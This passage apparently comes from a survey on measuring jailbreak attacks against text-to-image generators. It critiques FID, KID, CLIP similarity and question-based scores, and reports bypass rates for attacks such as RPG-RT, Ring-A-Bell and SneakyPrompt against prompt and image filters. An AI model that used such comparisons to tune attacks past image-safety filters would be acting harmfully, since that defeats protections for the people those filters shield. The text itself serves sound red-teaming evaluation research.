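A tester could estimate the effect of style by giving the same harmless prompts to both generators and calculating the FID between the two sets of images. If the target system's safety measures can be switched off, taking the reference images from the same generator is simpler. Cao and colleagues did neither in their comparison, so their FID of 192.11 for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 includes an unknown contribution from DALL·E 3's style. It also comes from only ten requests, and small samples tend to raise FID.

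FID also depends on how varied the reference images are. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with six collections of real pictures. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID improved on two collections of faces but got worse on three collections of varied scenes.

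This seems to happen because FID combines the quality of individual images with how fully they cover the reference set's variety. Lee and Pak found that FID tracked quality more closely for the faces and coverage more closely for the varied scenes, where a loss of coverage can outweigh better pictures. Differences in how tightly each collection's features clustered explained 71% of the differences in trend, though the estimate rests on only six collections.

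Comparing FID across categories of forbidden content is therefore risky. On SLD-strong, RPG-RT's FID was 58.58 for nudity and 193.58 for violence. The two reference sets differ in content, and the violence set has only 30 requests, compared with 95 for nudity, so the higher FID doesn't show that the violent images matched the requests less closely.

### The Gaussian assumption

Inception features don't follow a Gaussian distribution. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) points out that the features are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) reports that three standard statistical tests on the features of 30,000 photographs all rejected a Gaussian. The paper argues that this is expected because the network learned to separate images into 1,000 classes, so its features should form clusters.

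Very different sets of images can have the same mean and covariance, so FID can miss the difference between them. In the one-feature example, suppose an attack produces only two pictures, one at −1 and one at +1, and repeats each 50 times. The mean is 0 and the spread is 1, so FID is 0, the best possible score. Similarly, Jayasumana and colleagues moved four clusters of points steadily apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the calculated distance from the original distribution stayed at 0.

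In an extreme case, Chen started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while a fresh set of real photographs scored 58.6. An attack that only rewords prompts is unlikely to produce such images by accident. The example matters more for anyone who uses FID as a target, because optimisation can lower it without improving the images.

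In all these failures, FID can be low despite a real difference between the distributions, because the difference is not in the mean or covariance. Apart from sampling error, a high FID still reflects a real difference in one or both.

### Distances without the assumption

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which keeps the Inception features but replaces the formula. A kernel is a function *k* that gives a similarity score for two images. KID averages these scores within each set and between the sets:

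$$\text{KID} = \operatorname{avg}\,k(a,a') + \operatorname{avg}\,k(r,r') - 2\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,r)$$

Here *a* and *a′* are two different attack images, and *r* and *r′* are two different reference images. If the sets are alike, all three averages are about equal and KID is close to 0. The kernel for two lists of features *x* and *y* is

$$k(x,y)=\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{2048}+1\right)^3$$

where *x·y* means multiplying matching features and adding up the results. Because of the cube, KID compares how lopsided the two distributions are, as well as their means and covariances. It also avoids FID's bias in small samples.

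CMMD, an alternative from Jayasumana and colleagues, has the same structure but uses CLIP embeddings and a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with the distance between two images. Despite its name, the kernel doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, and in principle it can detect any difference between two distributions.

In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce the Monge Inception Distance (MIND) for comparing two sets of images. They choose a random direction in feature space and measure how far each image lies along it. They sort the measurements within each set, pair them between the sets in order, and average the squared differences. They repeat this for many directions, and 100 to 1,000 were enough in their tests. MIND with 5,000 images closely tracked FID with 50,000 and was more than 100 times faster to calculate.

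The one-feature example shows how these distances differ. The table assumes that the reference, drifted and over-scattered sets are bell-shaped. It uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and omits the constant multipliers in CMMD and MIND. The columns have different scales, so only values in the same column are comparable.

| Attack's images | FID | KID's kernel | Gaussian kernel | Sorting, as in MIND |
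|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 1 | 22 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Identical | 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Over-scattered | 1 | 27 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Two pictures, each repeated 50 times | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

KID also misses the two repeated pictures, because that set matches the reference in mean, spread and skew. The Gaussian kernel and the sorting method both detect them, but none of the four measures identifies the fault. *CADMA* (2026) makes the same criticism of FID and CMMD, since a better score doesn't show whether a generator's images are more faithful, more varied or both.

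Chen's own measure, ZID, is meant to fix this by giving a direction as well as a distance. It measures how similar the images are within each set, then shuffles images between the sets many times to estimate what differences chance would produce. ZID indicates too little spread if the generated images are unusually similar to one another, and too much if they are unusually dissimilar. It would therefore distinguish the identical set from the over-scattered one, though it gives no direction when its component tests conflict.

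Chen tested how often each measure detected a change, using 200 images per set and a threshold that allows 5% false alarms. When the features shrank by 5%, ZID detected the change 97% of the time, MIND 18%, FID 8% and KID 6%. When two of ten kinds of object were missing from the images, FID had the highest detection rate, at 93% compared with 85% for ZID. FID therefore detects the loss of whole subjects much more reliably than a slight increase in similarity across all the images. Chen ran these tests on ordinary photographs, so the figures may not hold for red-teaming images.

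### Inception features and human judgement

A better formula can't help if the features leave out what matters. Inception-v3 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, most with one prominent object. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the distance in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). In portraits these parts were usually outside the face, and in bedrooms they were often a single object. In red-teaming, the forbidden detail, such as a wound or a particular person's face, could likewise barely change the Inception features.

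Stein and colleagues also ran an experiment with more than 1,000 paid participants, who saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets, and a generator did well if people often mistook its images for real ones. FID did not correlate strongly with these results except on CIFAR10, a dataset of very small, simple pictures. People generally found images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs higher. The researchers checked whether more varied images explained the GANs' better scores, and found that they didn't.

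Jayasumana and colleagues found a sharper contradiction between FID and human raters when they compared Muse, a text-to-image generator, with a version stopped early to make its pictures worse. Raters preferred the full version for 92.5% of prompts and the shortened one for 6.9%. Yet the shortened version had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40. KID also ranked it higher, but CMMD ranked the full version higher, as the raters did. In another test, slightly distorting a model's internal representation of its images improved FID, so the steady rise in FID that Heusel and colleagues saw doesn't hold for every kind of damage.

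All of these comparisons were with real photographs, and the raters judged realism or visual quality. A red-teamer instead wants to know whether an attack's images match what the undefended model would have produced. The studies give good reason to distrust FID as a measure of image quality, but they don't show how well it matches human judgments of lost meaning.

### Newer features

Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. In their maps, DINOv2 responded to the structure of the whole image as well as to the main objects. The resulting distance, often written FD-DINOv2, agreed much better with their participants' judgments, but it still gave more weight to realism than to variety. One generator got a very strong score even though its images within each class were noticeably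 repetitive, so users of FD-DINOv2 still need to check for repeated images.

The two groups disagree about how much the formula matters. Jayasumana and colleagues blame both the features and the Gaussian assumption. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators almost identically when they used the same features, and concluded that the choice of features was the main problem. Both can be right, because Stein and colleagues compared large sets of images from ordinary generators, and such sets rarely resemble two pictures repeated 50 times. An attack that keeps producing the same few pictures could come much closer to that case, so red-teamers have more reason than most to change the formula as well as the features.

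Neither change removes the dependence on the reference set. When Lee and Pak repeated their experiment with KID and with DINOv2 features, the trend still depended on which collection they used as the reference. In red-teaming, a distance based on DINOv2 would still measure closeness to the undefended model's images.

Some researchers now report several distances together. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FD-DINOv2 and CMMD alongside FID and KID for a new image-generation method. The method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine settings, but two alternatives had a better CMMD in one of them. The generator in that setting builds its images in a space based on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure there. Red-teamers who report both CMMD and CLIP similarity face a similar overlap. Both measures depend on CLIP, so a fault that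 CLIP's embeddings don't capture could go unnoticed in both.

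## CLIP similarity: how it is calculated and what moves it

Unlike FID, CLIP similarity can detect that the picture for one request shows the scene from another. It also works on a single image.

### One space for images and text

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding of the same length, 512 numbers in a common version called ViT-B/32. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how OpenAI trained both encoders on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step used 32,768 of these pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lower the image's similarity to the other 32,767 texts.

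The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

CLIP similarity is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two embeddings, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The value is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

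Herzog and Wang (2026) show in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that an image's similarities to enough different texts fix its position in the embedding space, and therefore its similarity to every other image. With 512 numbers per embedding, 512 suitable texts are enough. Some researchers had doubted that similarities between two images meant much, because CLIP's training compares images only with texts, but the paper rejects this argument.

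### Two measures on different scales

Let *v* be the embedding of an attack's image, $r_1$ to $r_K$ the embeddings of the *K* reference images for the same request, and *t* the embedding of the original request's text. Then:

$$\text{CLIP similarity}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(v,r_k)$$

$$\text{CLIP score}=\cos(v,t)$$

The CLIP score needs no reference images. It should compare the generated image with the original request, because comparing it with the altered prompt would only measure how well the generator followed the rewording.

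*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the text measure to judge captions for photographs. The cosines ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the paper multiplied them by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. Other papers leave out the multiplication but keep the name. *LogicVal* (2026), for example, defines CLIPScore as the raw cosine.

The same number can be good or bad depending on the scale. A raw CLIP score of 0.26, which some studies accept as a match, becomes 0.65 when multiplied by 2.5. But Cao and colleagues consider a CLIP similarity of about 0.65 too low to be reasonable.

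Two images usually score higher than an image and its own caption because CLIP places all images in one narrow region of the embedding space and all texts in another. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this with 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The average cosine was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions, although most pairs had little to do with each other. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart.

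These three figures also imply an average for a photograph and a randomly chosen caption. When all embeddings have length 1, the squared length of a group's centre is almost exactly the average cosine within the group, and the product of the two centres is the average cosine between the groups. So:

$$0.82^2 \approx 0.47+0.51-2\times(\text{average image-text cosine})$$

The average image-text cosine is therefore about 0.15, far below the 0.47 for two photographs. Liang and colleagues argue that the networks' random starting weights create the gap and the training method preserves it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training and flaws in the training data.

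### Reference points

According to Cao and colleagues, completely unrelated images have a CLIP similarity of about 0.5. They cite a comparison on GitHub, but the 0.47 from Liang and colleagues supports the figure. However, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) also used COCO and found an average of only about 0.3 between images and about 0 between images and captions. The studies may have used different versions of CLIP.

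A tester can measure the baseline by comparing each attack image with the reference images for other requests. In red-teaming, this baseline will probably be higher than for random photographs, because all the requests in a category ask for similar forbidden content. Comparing one request's reference images with each other gives a realistic upper end for the scores, which will be below 1 because each image started from different noise.

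Suppose unrelated images have a baseline CLIP similarity of 0.60, and the undefended model's reference images for one request have an average similarity of 0.80 with one another. An attack that scores 0.70 is then halfway between those two levels, so the raw score makes it look better than it is.

In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unaltered requests to FLUX.1-schnell, an open generator, and the resulting images had an average CLIP score of 0.288. They treat this average as an upper bound for attacks, and count an image as a match if it scores 0.26 or more. Cao and colleagues used the same threshold when they ran SneakyPrompt.

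| Comparison | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images, according to Cao and colleagues | CLIP similarity | about 0.5 |
| Random pairs of COCO photographs, Liang and colleagues | CLIP similarity | 0.47 |
| Random photograph and caption, implied by the same study | CLIP score | about 0.15 |
| Unaltered requests on FLUX.1-schnell, Chen and colleagues | CLIP score | 0.288 |
| Common pass mark | CLIP score | 0.26 |

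Small differences in CLIP score can therefore be important. When Chen and colleagues compared attacks on FLUX.1-schnell, the average scores all fell between 0.223 and 0.279. The same paper reports an "image similarity" of 75.48%, which isn't on the same scale as the CLIP similarities of around 0.75 in Cao and colleagues' results because it comes from a different network, ResNet-50.

### A check against human judgement

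Chen and colleagues also tested whether the CLIP score agrees with people. Four annotators looked at 200 images and judged whether each one matched the original request fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then sorted the images into three bands by CLIP score:

| Human judgement | Below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.26 | Above 0.26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 39 | 7 | 3 | 49 |
| Partial match | 5 | 47 | 8 | 60 |
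| Full match | 4 | 9 | 78 | 91 |
| Total | 48 | 63 | 89 | 200 |

The band agreed with the human judgement for 164 images, or 82%, with a kappa of about 0.72, well above chance. Of the 89 images above the pass mark of 0.26, people judged 88% to be full matches and 3% to be complete failures. Of the 91 full matches, 13 fell short of it. This is good evidence that the CLIP score can separate clear matches from clear failures on images like these.

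The check is much weaker evidence for ranking attacks. Chen and colleagues report averages of 0.2762 for their own attack and 0.2701 for a rival called JailFuzzer, both in the top band. The check didn't test whether people would notice a difference of 0.006. It also used the CLIP score, so it doesn't validate CLIP similarity or its 0.5 baseline.

The attack accepts only images that score at least 0.26, but 111 of the 200 images were in the two lower bands, so the sample evidently included many that the attack would have rejected. Agreement could be lower on accepted images alone, because clear failures are easy to recognise.

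### Similar in harm or similar in scene

CLIP similarity combines everything in the picture into one number. Cao and colleagues point out that two images can get a high similarity score because both are harmful or because both show the same harmless scene, and the number doesn't distinguish these cases.

In the bicycle test, one attack might produce an image with the postman, the bakery and the rain, but without the bicycle, which is the violation. Another might produce the mountain cycle race, which has the violation but the wrong scene. Both images share something with the reference images, so each could have a CLIP similarity of 0.70.

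In Cao and colleagues' tests on requests about politicians, an attack called P4D-N had the highest CLIP similarity of any attack against one prompt filter, 0.83, but its ASR was 0%. RPG-RT had a lower CLIP similarity, 0.76, and an ASR of 41%. The P4D-N average covers only the images that got past the filter, possibly very few, and none of them counted as a violation.

Replacing CLIP with another general-purpose image network probably wouldn't help. Herzog and Wang tested how well similarity to one photograph found others of the same animal in a simple collection of cat and dog photographs. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100, DINOv2 81.8 and the newer DINOv3 84.3. CLIP scored 99.3 when they searched with text instead, so it could clearly tell cats from dogs. Its score was lower when searching with a photograph because pictures of a cat and a dog can be alike in other ways, such as showing the same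 sofa. Herzog and Wang propose measuring similarity only along the directions in the embedding space that matter for the task.

Another solution is to set separate thresholds for similarity to the original request and for harmfulness. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if its image passes both. The postman without his bicycle would fail on harmfulness, and the cycle race should fail on similarity.

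### Separating harmfulness from the scene

Cao and colleagues trained a model to split each CLIP embedding into a harm score between 0 and 1 and a list of numbers describing the rest of the scene. The model is a single layer of learned weights on top of CLIP's image encoder.

They trained it on pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from rewordings of the same original request, but the detector had labelled one a violation and the other harmless. The training minimised the sum of four loss terms, each of which penalises a different mistake:

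| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A harm score that is not clearly higher for the violation than for the harmless image | Makes the harm score rank images by severity |
| Innocuous content | Any difference between the scene parts of the two images | Keeps harmfulness out of the scene part |
| Similarity | Scene parts whose cosine differs from the CLIP similarity of the harmless images for the same two requests | Makes the scene part reflect how alike two scenes are |
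| Reconstruction | Failure to rebuild the original CLIP embedding from the two parts | Stops the model from discarding information |

The harm term for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\text{harm score of violation}-\text{harm score of harmless image})$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the violation scores 0.8 and the harmless image 0.3, the loss is 0.47. If the scores are the other way round, it is 0.97.

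The terms also correct one another. The innocuous-content term alone would be satisfied if every image had the same scene part, but then the scene part would be useless. The similarity term prevents this by requiring different scenes to have different scene parts.

On images kept out of training, the scoring model had an average F1 of 0.9118. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

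Precision and recall of 91% each, for example, would give an F1 of 0.91. But the labels came from the detector, NudeNet, so the F1 measures agreement with NudeNet rather than with people. If NudeNet misses a violation, a scoring model that also misses it is counted as correct.

Cao and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each original request, picking the one with the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate. This suits their purpose of ranking different images for the same request. A tester who needed one threshold for all requests might get a lower F1.

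The F1 measures only the harm score's performance. The scene part could be less reliable, because the training depends on both images in a pair showing the same harmless scene. If one rewording produced the postman and another the mountain race, the innocuous-content term would train the model to treat the two scenes as the same.

RPG-RT uses the separated scores to guide its search for prompts, but Cao and colleagues report ordinary CLIP similarity, which still combines the harmful content and the rest of the scene in one score. To avoid this, a tester could check the similarity of the scene parts against human judgements, then report it next to ASR.

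### Details, quality and repetition

CLIP is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues gave it 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and one in which a single noun was wrong, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

CLIP is much worse at matching properties to objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this with computer-made scenes of two objects. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. It was right 50% to 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A CLIP score would therefore barely change if the prompt asked for a postman in a blue coat with a red bicycle and the image showed a red coat and a blue bicycle.

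The image embeddings did contain the information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them, which correctly named each object's property at least 95% of the time on new combinations. CLIP similarity compares images with images, so it might handle such swaps better than the CLIP score, but a classifier can pick out a detail that hardly changes the overall cosine.

Counting is another weakness of the CLIP score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. The CLIP score's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.22 for the number of objects and 0.54 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was not among the best two measures in any of the eight categories.

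The original CLIP reads at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long request may not affect the score. *LogicVal* therefore uses Long-CLIP, a modified version.

CLIP similarity and the CLIP score are also poor measures of image quality. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, so bent spokes or a malformed hand may have little effect on the score. *CulturalFrames* (2025) compared six automatic measures, including CLIPScore, with human ratings of image quality, and all six correlated poorly.

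Other faults don't show in the average either. An attack that returns the same picture of a red bicycle 100 times can have the same CLIP similarity as one that returns 100 different pictures, because the calculation never compares the images with one another. An average of 0.675 could mean that every image scored 0.675, or that half scored 0.85 and half 0.50. In the second case, half the images may show the requested scene and the rest something unrelated, so testers should report the spread of scores as well as the average.

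### Attacks that optimise for CLIP

A high CLIP score is weak evidence that an attack preserved the request's meaning if the attack used CLIP to choose its prompts. Chen and colleagues' attack keeps revising a prompt until the image scores at least 0.26 or the attack runs out of tries. They average the score over successful attempts only, so an average above 0.26 is almost guaranteed on the generator used for the search.

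The average CLIP similarity was 0.2762 on FLUX.1-schnell, where the search took place. When Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to other generators without further searching, it was 0.2647 on DALL·E 3 and 0.2578 on Stable Diffusion XL. The Stable Diffusion XL average is below the paper's pass mark. Differences between the generators may explain some of the drop, since the paper's baseline of 0.288 for unaltered requests applies only to FLUX.1-schnell.

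In another experiment, adding CLIP feedback to the attack raised the average CLIP score from 0.2557 to 0.2760. The images may have matched the requests better, or the search may have found images that exploit CLIP's weaknesses, such as one with all the right objects in the wrong arrangement. We can't tell which from the CLIP score. We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' human check either, because it didn't compare images from before and after the feedback.

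RPG-RT has a milder form of the problem. Its scoring model uses CLIP embeddings to choose between prompts, so its CLIP similarity isn't an independent result and has an advantage over that of attacks that never used CLIP. As with detectors, scoring the final images with something the attack didn't use solves this.

### Asking questions about the picture

One alternative is to ask a vision-language model about the image. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole description. TIFA and DSG break the description into smaller questions. For the postman, these could be whether there is a postman, whether there is a bakery and whether it is raining. A separate question about the bicycle would allow the violation to be scored separately from the scene.

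Soft-TIFA takes the probability of each correct answer and combines them using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Suppose the bicycle, bakery and rain each get 0.95, but the postman is missing and gets 0.02. The arithmetic mean is 0.72, which looks acceptable. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four values multiplied together, is 0.36, and it suits a tester who needs the complete scene.

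*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with human ratings on three collections of generated images. The table shows the rank correlations. The question-based measures all used the same recent model, Qwen3.5-27B. The last column shows their accuracy on a separate test of descriptions that say something is absent.

| Measure | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Absent objects |
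|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 19% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 85% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 87% |

Soft-TIFA did badly on absent objects because it assumes that the right answer is always "yes". If the description is "a street with no bicycles" and the question is whether there is a bicycle, a correct image gets a low score. DEPICT avoids this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the description alone. Its score for a question is the probability that the answers agree:

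$$\text{agreement}=p_{\text{image}}\,p_{\text{text}}+(1-p_{\text{image}})(1-p_{\text{text}})$$

Each *p* is the probability of "yes", and the formula assumes that the model answers only "yes" or "no". If *p* is 0.05 for the image and 0.02 for the description, the agreement is 0.93, whereas Soft-TIFA would give 0.05. DEPICT averages these scores, giving more weight to questions that the description clearly answers, and combines the average with the score from a VQAScore-style question about the whole description.

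*KnowVis* (2026) tested images that require factual knowledge, such as scientific diagrams. CLIPScore's correlations with human labels ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, and structured questions did better in all three subject areas.

Question-based scores don't always outperform CLIP, though. In the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues, TIFA was much better than CLIP at counting, with a correlation of 0.53, but worse at arrangements in depth, with 0.20 against CLIP's 0.32. Question-based scores also tended to cluster near 1, which makes it hard to separate good images from very good ones. That matters less in red-teaming, where the tester mainly needs to know whether the image shows the scene.

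Questions about content don't solve the problem of image quality either. TIFA was among the six measures that correlated poorly with quality ratings in *CulturalFrames*. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples of distorted images that received low ratings from people but high scores from popular automatic tests. A tester can ask about quality separately, as in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), where a vision-language model judged whether an unwanted concept was absent, how well the image matched the prompt and how good it looked. On 120 images, the model agreed with people 91% of the time about the unwanted concept, and its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.71 for prompt match and 0.77 for quality.

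Automatic judges also go out of date. *EPIC* (2026) warns that GenEval, an older test that relies partly on CLIP, can mark correct images from current generators as wrong. When GPT-5.5 re-examined images that GenEval had rejected, it accepted some of them, including for a prompt as simple as five cars on a street.

These comparisons mostly used ordinary pictures rather than forbidden ones. A model that refuses to label sexual images, as GPT-4.1 often did for Kharlapenko and colleagues, may also refuse to answer harmless questions about them. Scoring only the images the model answered questions about could then leave out the most explicit violations.

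## Blocked prompts and small samples

When a safety filter blocks an attempt, there is no image to score with FID or CLIP similarity. The filter therefore affects which images the tester compares with the reference images, and how many. Two attacks whose images are equally faithful to the requests can get different scores just because the filter blocked one of them more often.

The type of filter also affects which images remain. A prompt filter usually treats the same prompt the same way each time, so it removes either all of a request's images or none of them. An image filter checks each picture separately and removes those that look most like violations. In the bicycle test, a prompt filter might remove all the pictures of the bakery and the school yard and leave 30 of the canal bridge. An image filter might leave a few pictures of each place, mostly those in which the bicycle is small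 or half hidden.

### Why FID rises as samples shrink

If an attack's images come from exactly the same distribution as the reference images, the true FID is 0. The measured FID will still be positive, because two random samples almost never have the same mean and covariance. FID can't go below 0, so there are no negative errors to offset the positive ones.

Part of the error comes from the means. With *N* attack images and *M* reference images, Bińkowski and colleagues give the average squared distance between the two measured means as

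$$\lVert\mu_a-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_a)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{M}$$

The first term is the true distance and the other two are noise. If both sets have the same covariance matrix, the noise is the trace of that matrix multiplied by (1/*N* + 1/*M*). For example, with a trace of 100 and 475 reference images, the noise adds 0.25 to FID with 2,850 attack images, 3.5 with 30 images, and 20 with five.

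The covariances cause a further error. A covariance matrix calculated from *N* images can describe variation in at most *N* − 1 directions, so with 2,048 Inception features and fewer than 2,049 images, it shows no variation in some directions. Two small samples will usually vary in different directions even if they come from the same source, and this mismatch increases the FID between them.

An example with two features shows how small samples can inflate FID. Suppose a generator produces four pictures equally often, with features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One sample contains the first two pictures and another contains the last two. Both samples have a mean of 0, but the first varies only in the first feature and the second only in the second. The measured FID is 4, although both samples come from the same generator and the true FID is 0. With real features, the directions in which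 the samples vary usually overlap partly, so the error is less extreme.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, describe the combined error with a simple approximation:

$$\text{FID}_N\approx\text{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}$$

Here $\text{FID}_N$ is the average score with *N* generated images and $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score with an unlimited number. The approximation follows from treating FID as a curved function of sample averages. The errors in those averages cancel out over many samples, but their squares leave a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/*N* for several generators and got nearly straight lines.

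The lines had different slopes, so *K* depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same design, and which of them had the better FID depended on the number of images. Using the same *N* for every generator therefore doesn't make a comparison completely fair. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 features in which the true FIDs were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8. With 50,000 samples, the measured values were about 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the order was wrong in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the order was right in all 100.

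### How large the error is

With tens of thousands of images, the error is often small enough to ignore. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compared scores from 50,000 and 25,000 images. Using half as many images raised FID by 0.66 on average and did not change the ranking of the methods.

Red-teaming studies often have hundreds of images or fewer, and at that size the error in FID can be larger than the differences a tester wants to measure. Chen's FID of 58.6 for real photographs, for example, came from comparing two sets of 512 from the same collection. *M3-Score* (2026) drew samples of different sizes from one collection of real radiology images, and the average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the samples grew. The average CMMD, which uses an unbiased formula, changed by a factor of only 1.04.

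When a strict filter leaves few images to score in red-teaming, the problem is similar to one in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026). The paper measures how well a generator draws medical images of small demographic groups, some with fewer than 100 images. A high FID for one of these groups could mean that the generator draws it badly, or just that the group is small. To separate the two, the paper reduced larger groups to 50 images and recalculated the scores. A Fréchet distance with features from a medical network rose by a median of 29% compared with 600 images, while KID on the same images didn't rise.

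### Applying this to Cao and colleagues

Cao and colleagues used 475 reference images for nudity, which can capture variation in at most 474 of the 2,048 dimensions. The images are also not fully independent, because there are five for each request, and pictures of the same scene add less information than pictures of different scenes.

If Cao and colleagues also made five reference images for each of their ten DALL·E 3 requests, they had 50 images, enough to capture variation in at most 49 dimensions. The four attacks they tested had FIDs of 192, 249, 319 and 379, and ASRs of 31.33%, 4.67%, 0.67% and 0%, respectively. The attacks with lower ASRs may have produced less faithful images, but DALL·E 3 may also have blocked them more often, leaving fewer images to score. The paper doesn't report how many images were used to calculate each FID.

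Subtracting Chen's 58.6 from Cao and colleagues' scores would be a mistake, even though that figure comes from sets of about the same size as the 475 reference images. One attack in their nudity results has an FID of 49.30, so the subtraction would give a negative number. The error depends on how varied the pictures are, and 95 requests for nudity are probably less varied than a general collection of photographs. Cao and colleagues also had up to 2,850 attack images to compare with the references.

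Results for the Ring-A-Bell attack show how much a prompt filter can change FID. All the filters in the table protected the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The altered prompts were almost certainly the same each time, because their perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the wording is, was 7,306.63 in every row.

| Filter | ASR | Requests with at least one violation | FID | CLIP similarity |
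|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter: keyword list | 0.74% | 1 of 95 | 215.02 | 0.72 |
| Prompt filter: text classifier | 1.02% | 1 of 95 | 177.33 | 0.75 |
| Prompt filter: GuardT2I | 0% | 0 of 95 | none | none |
| Image filter: image classifier | 79.54% | 95 of 95 | 73.93 | 0.69 |

An ASR of 0.74% is 21 violations in 2,850 attempts, all from one prompt. If the keyword list blocked the other 94 prompts, the FID of 215 compares 30 pictures of one scene with 475 pictures of 95 scenes. Some of those 94 prompts may have passed and produced harmless images, in which case the FID calculation included more than 30 pictures from the attack.

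Sampling error accounts for only part of such a high FID, because even a million pictures of one scene would differ, as a set, from pictures of 95 scenes. CLIP similarity compares each picture with the reference images for its own request, so missing requests don't lower it in the same way. Here the similarity was slightly higher with the keyword list than with the image filter, so there is no sign that the images that produced the FID of 215 were less faithful to their requests.

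### The same attack at 5% and 91%

Zhang and colleagues report both the bypass rate (the share of prompts that are not blocked) and FID for seven attacks, which makes it easier to see how the two are related. They used 100 prompts in each of four categories and averaged the results across categories. The table compares a prompt filter with an image filter on the same generator. RAB stands for Ring-A-Bell.

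| Attack | Bypass rate, prompt filter | FID | Bypass rate, image filter | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | 5% | 304 | 91% | 133 |
| MMA | 8% | 301 | 94% | 104 |
| PGJ | 8% | 272 | 99% | 118 |
| SGT | 22% | 216 | 99% | 108 |
| DACA | 33% | 197 | 100% | 139 |
| SneakyPrompt | 67% | 116 | 98% | 110 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 94% | 126 | 100% | 117 |

The prompt filter mainly changed which prompts produced an image. It doesn't alter the images it lets through, and RAB and MMA couldn't adapt their prompts to each filter because they don't query the target system while building them. RAB's scores therefore don't show that the filter made its images much less like the reference images.

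Against the prompt filter, FID falls almost steadily as the bypass rate rises. Small samples would produce this pattern. A bypass rate of 5% leaves about five prompts per category, and the paper's ASR formula assumes one image per prompt. If FID was also calculated from one image per prompt, each category had about five images at that rate.

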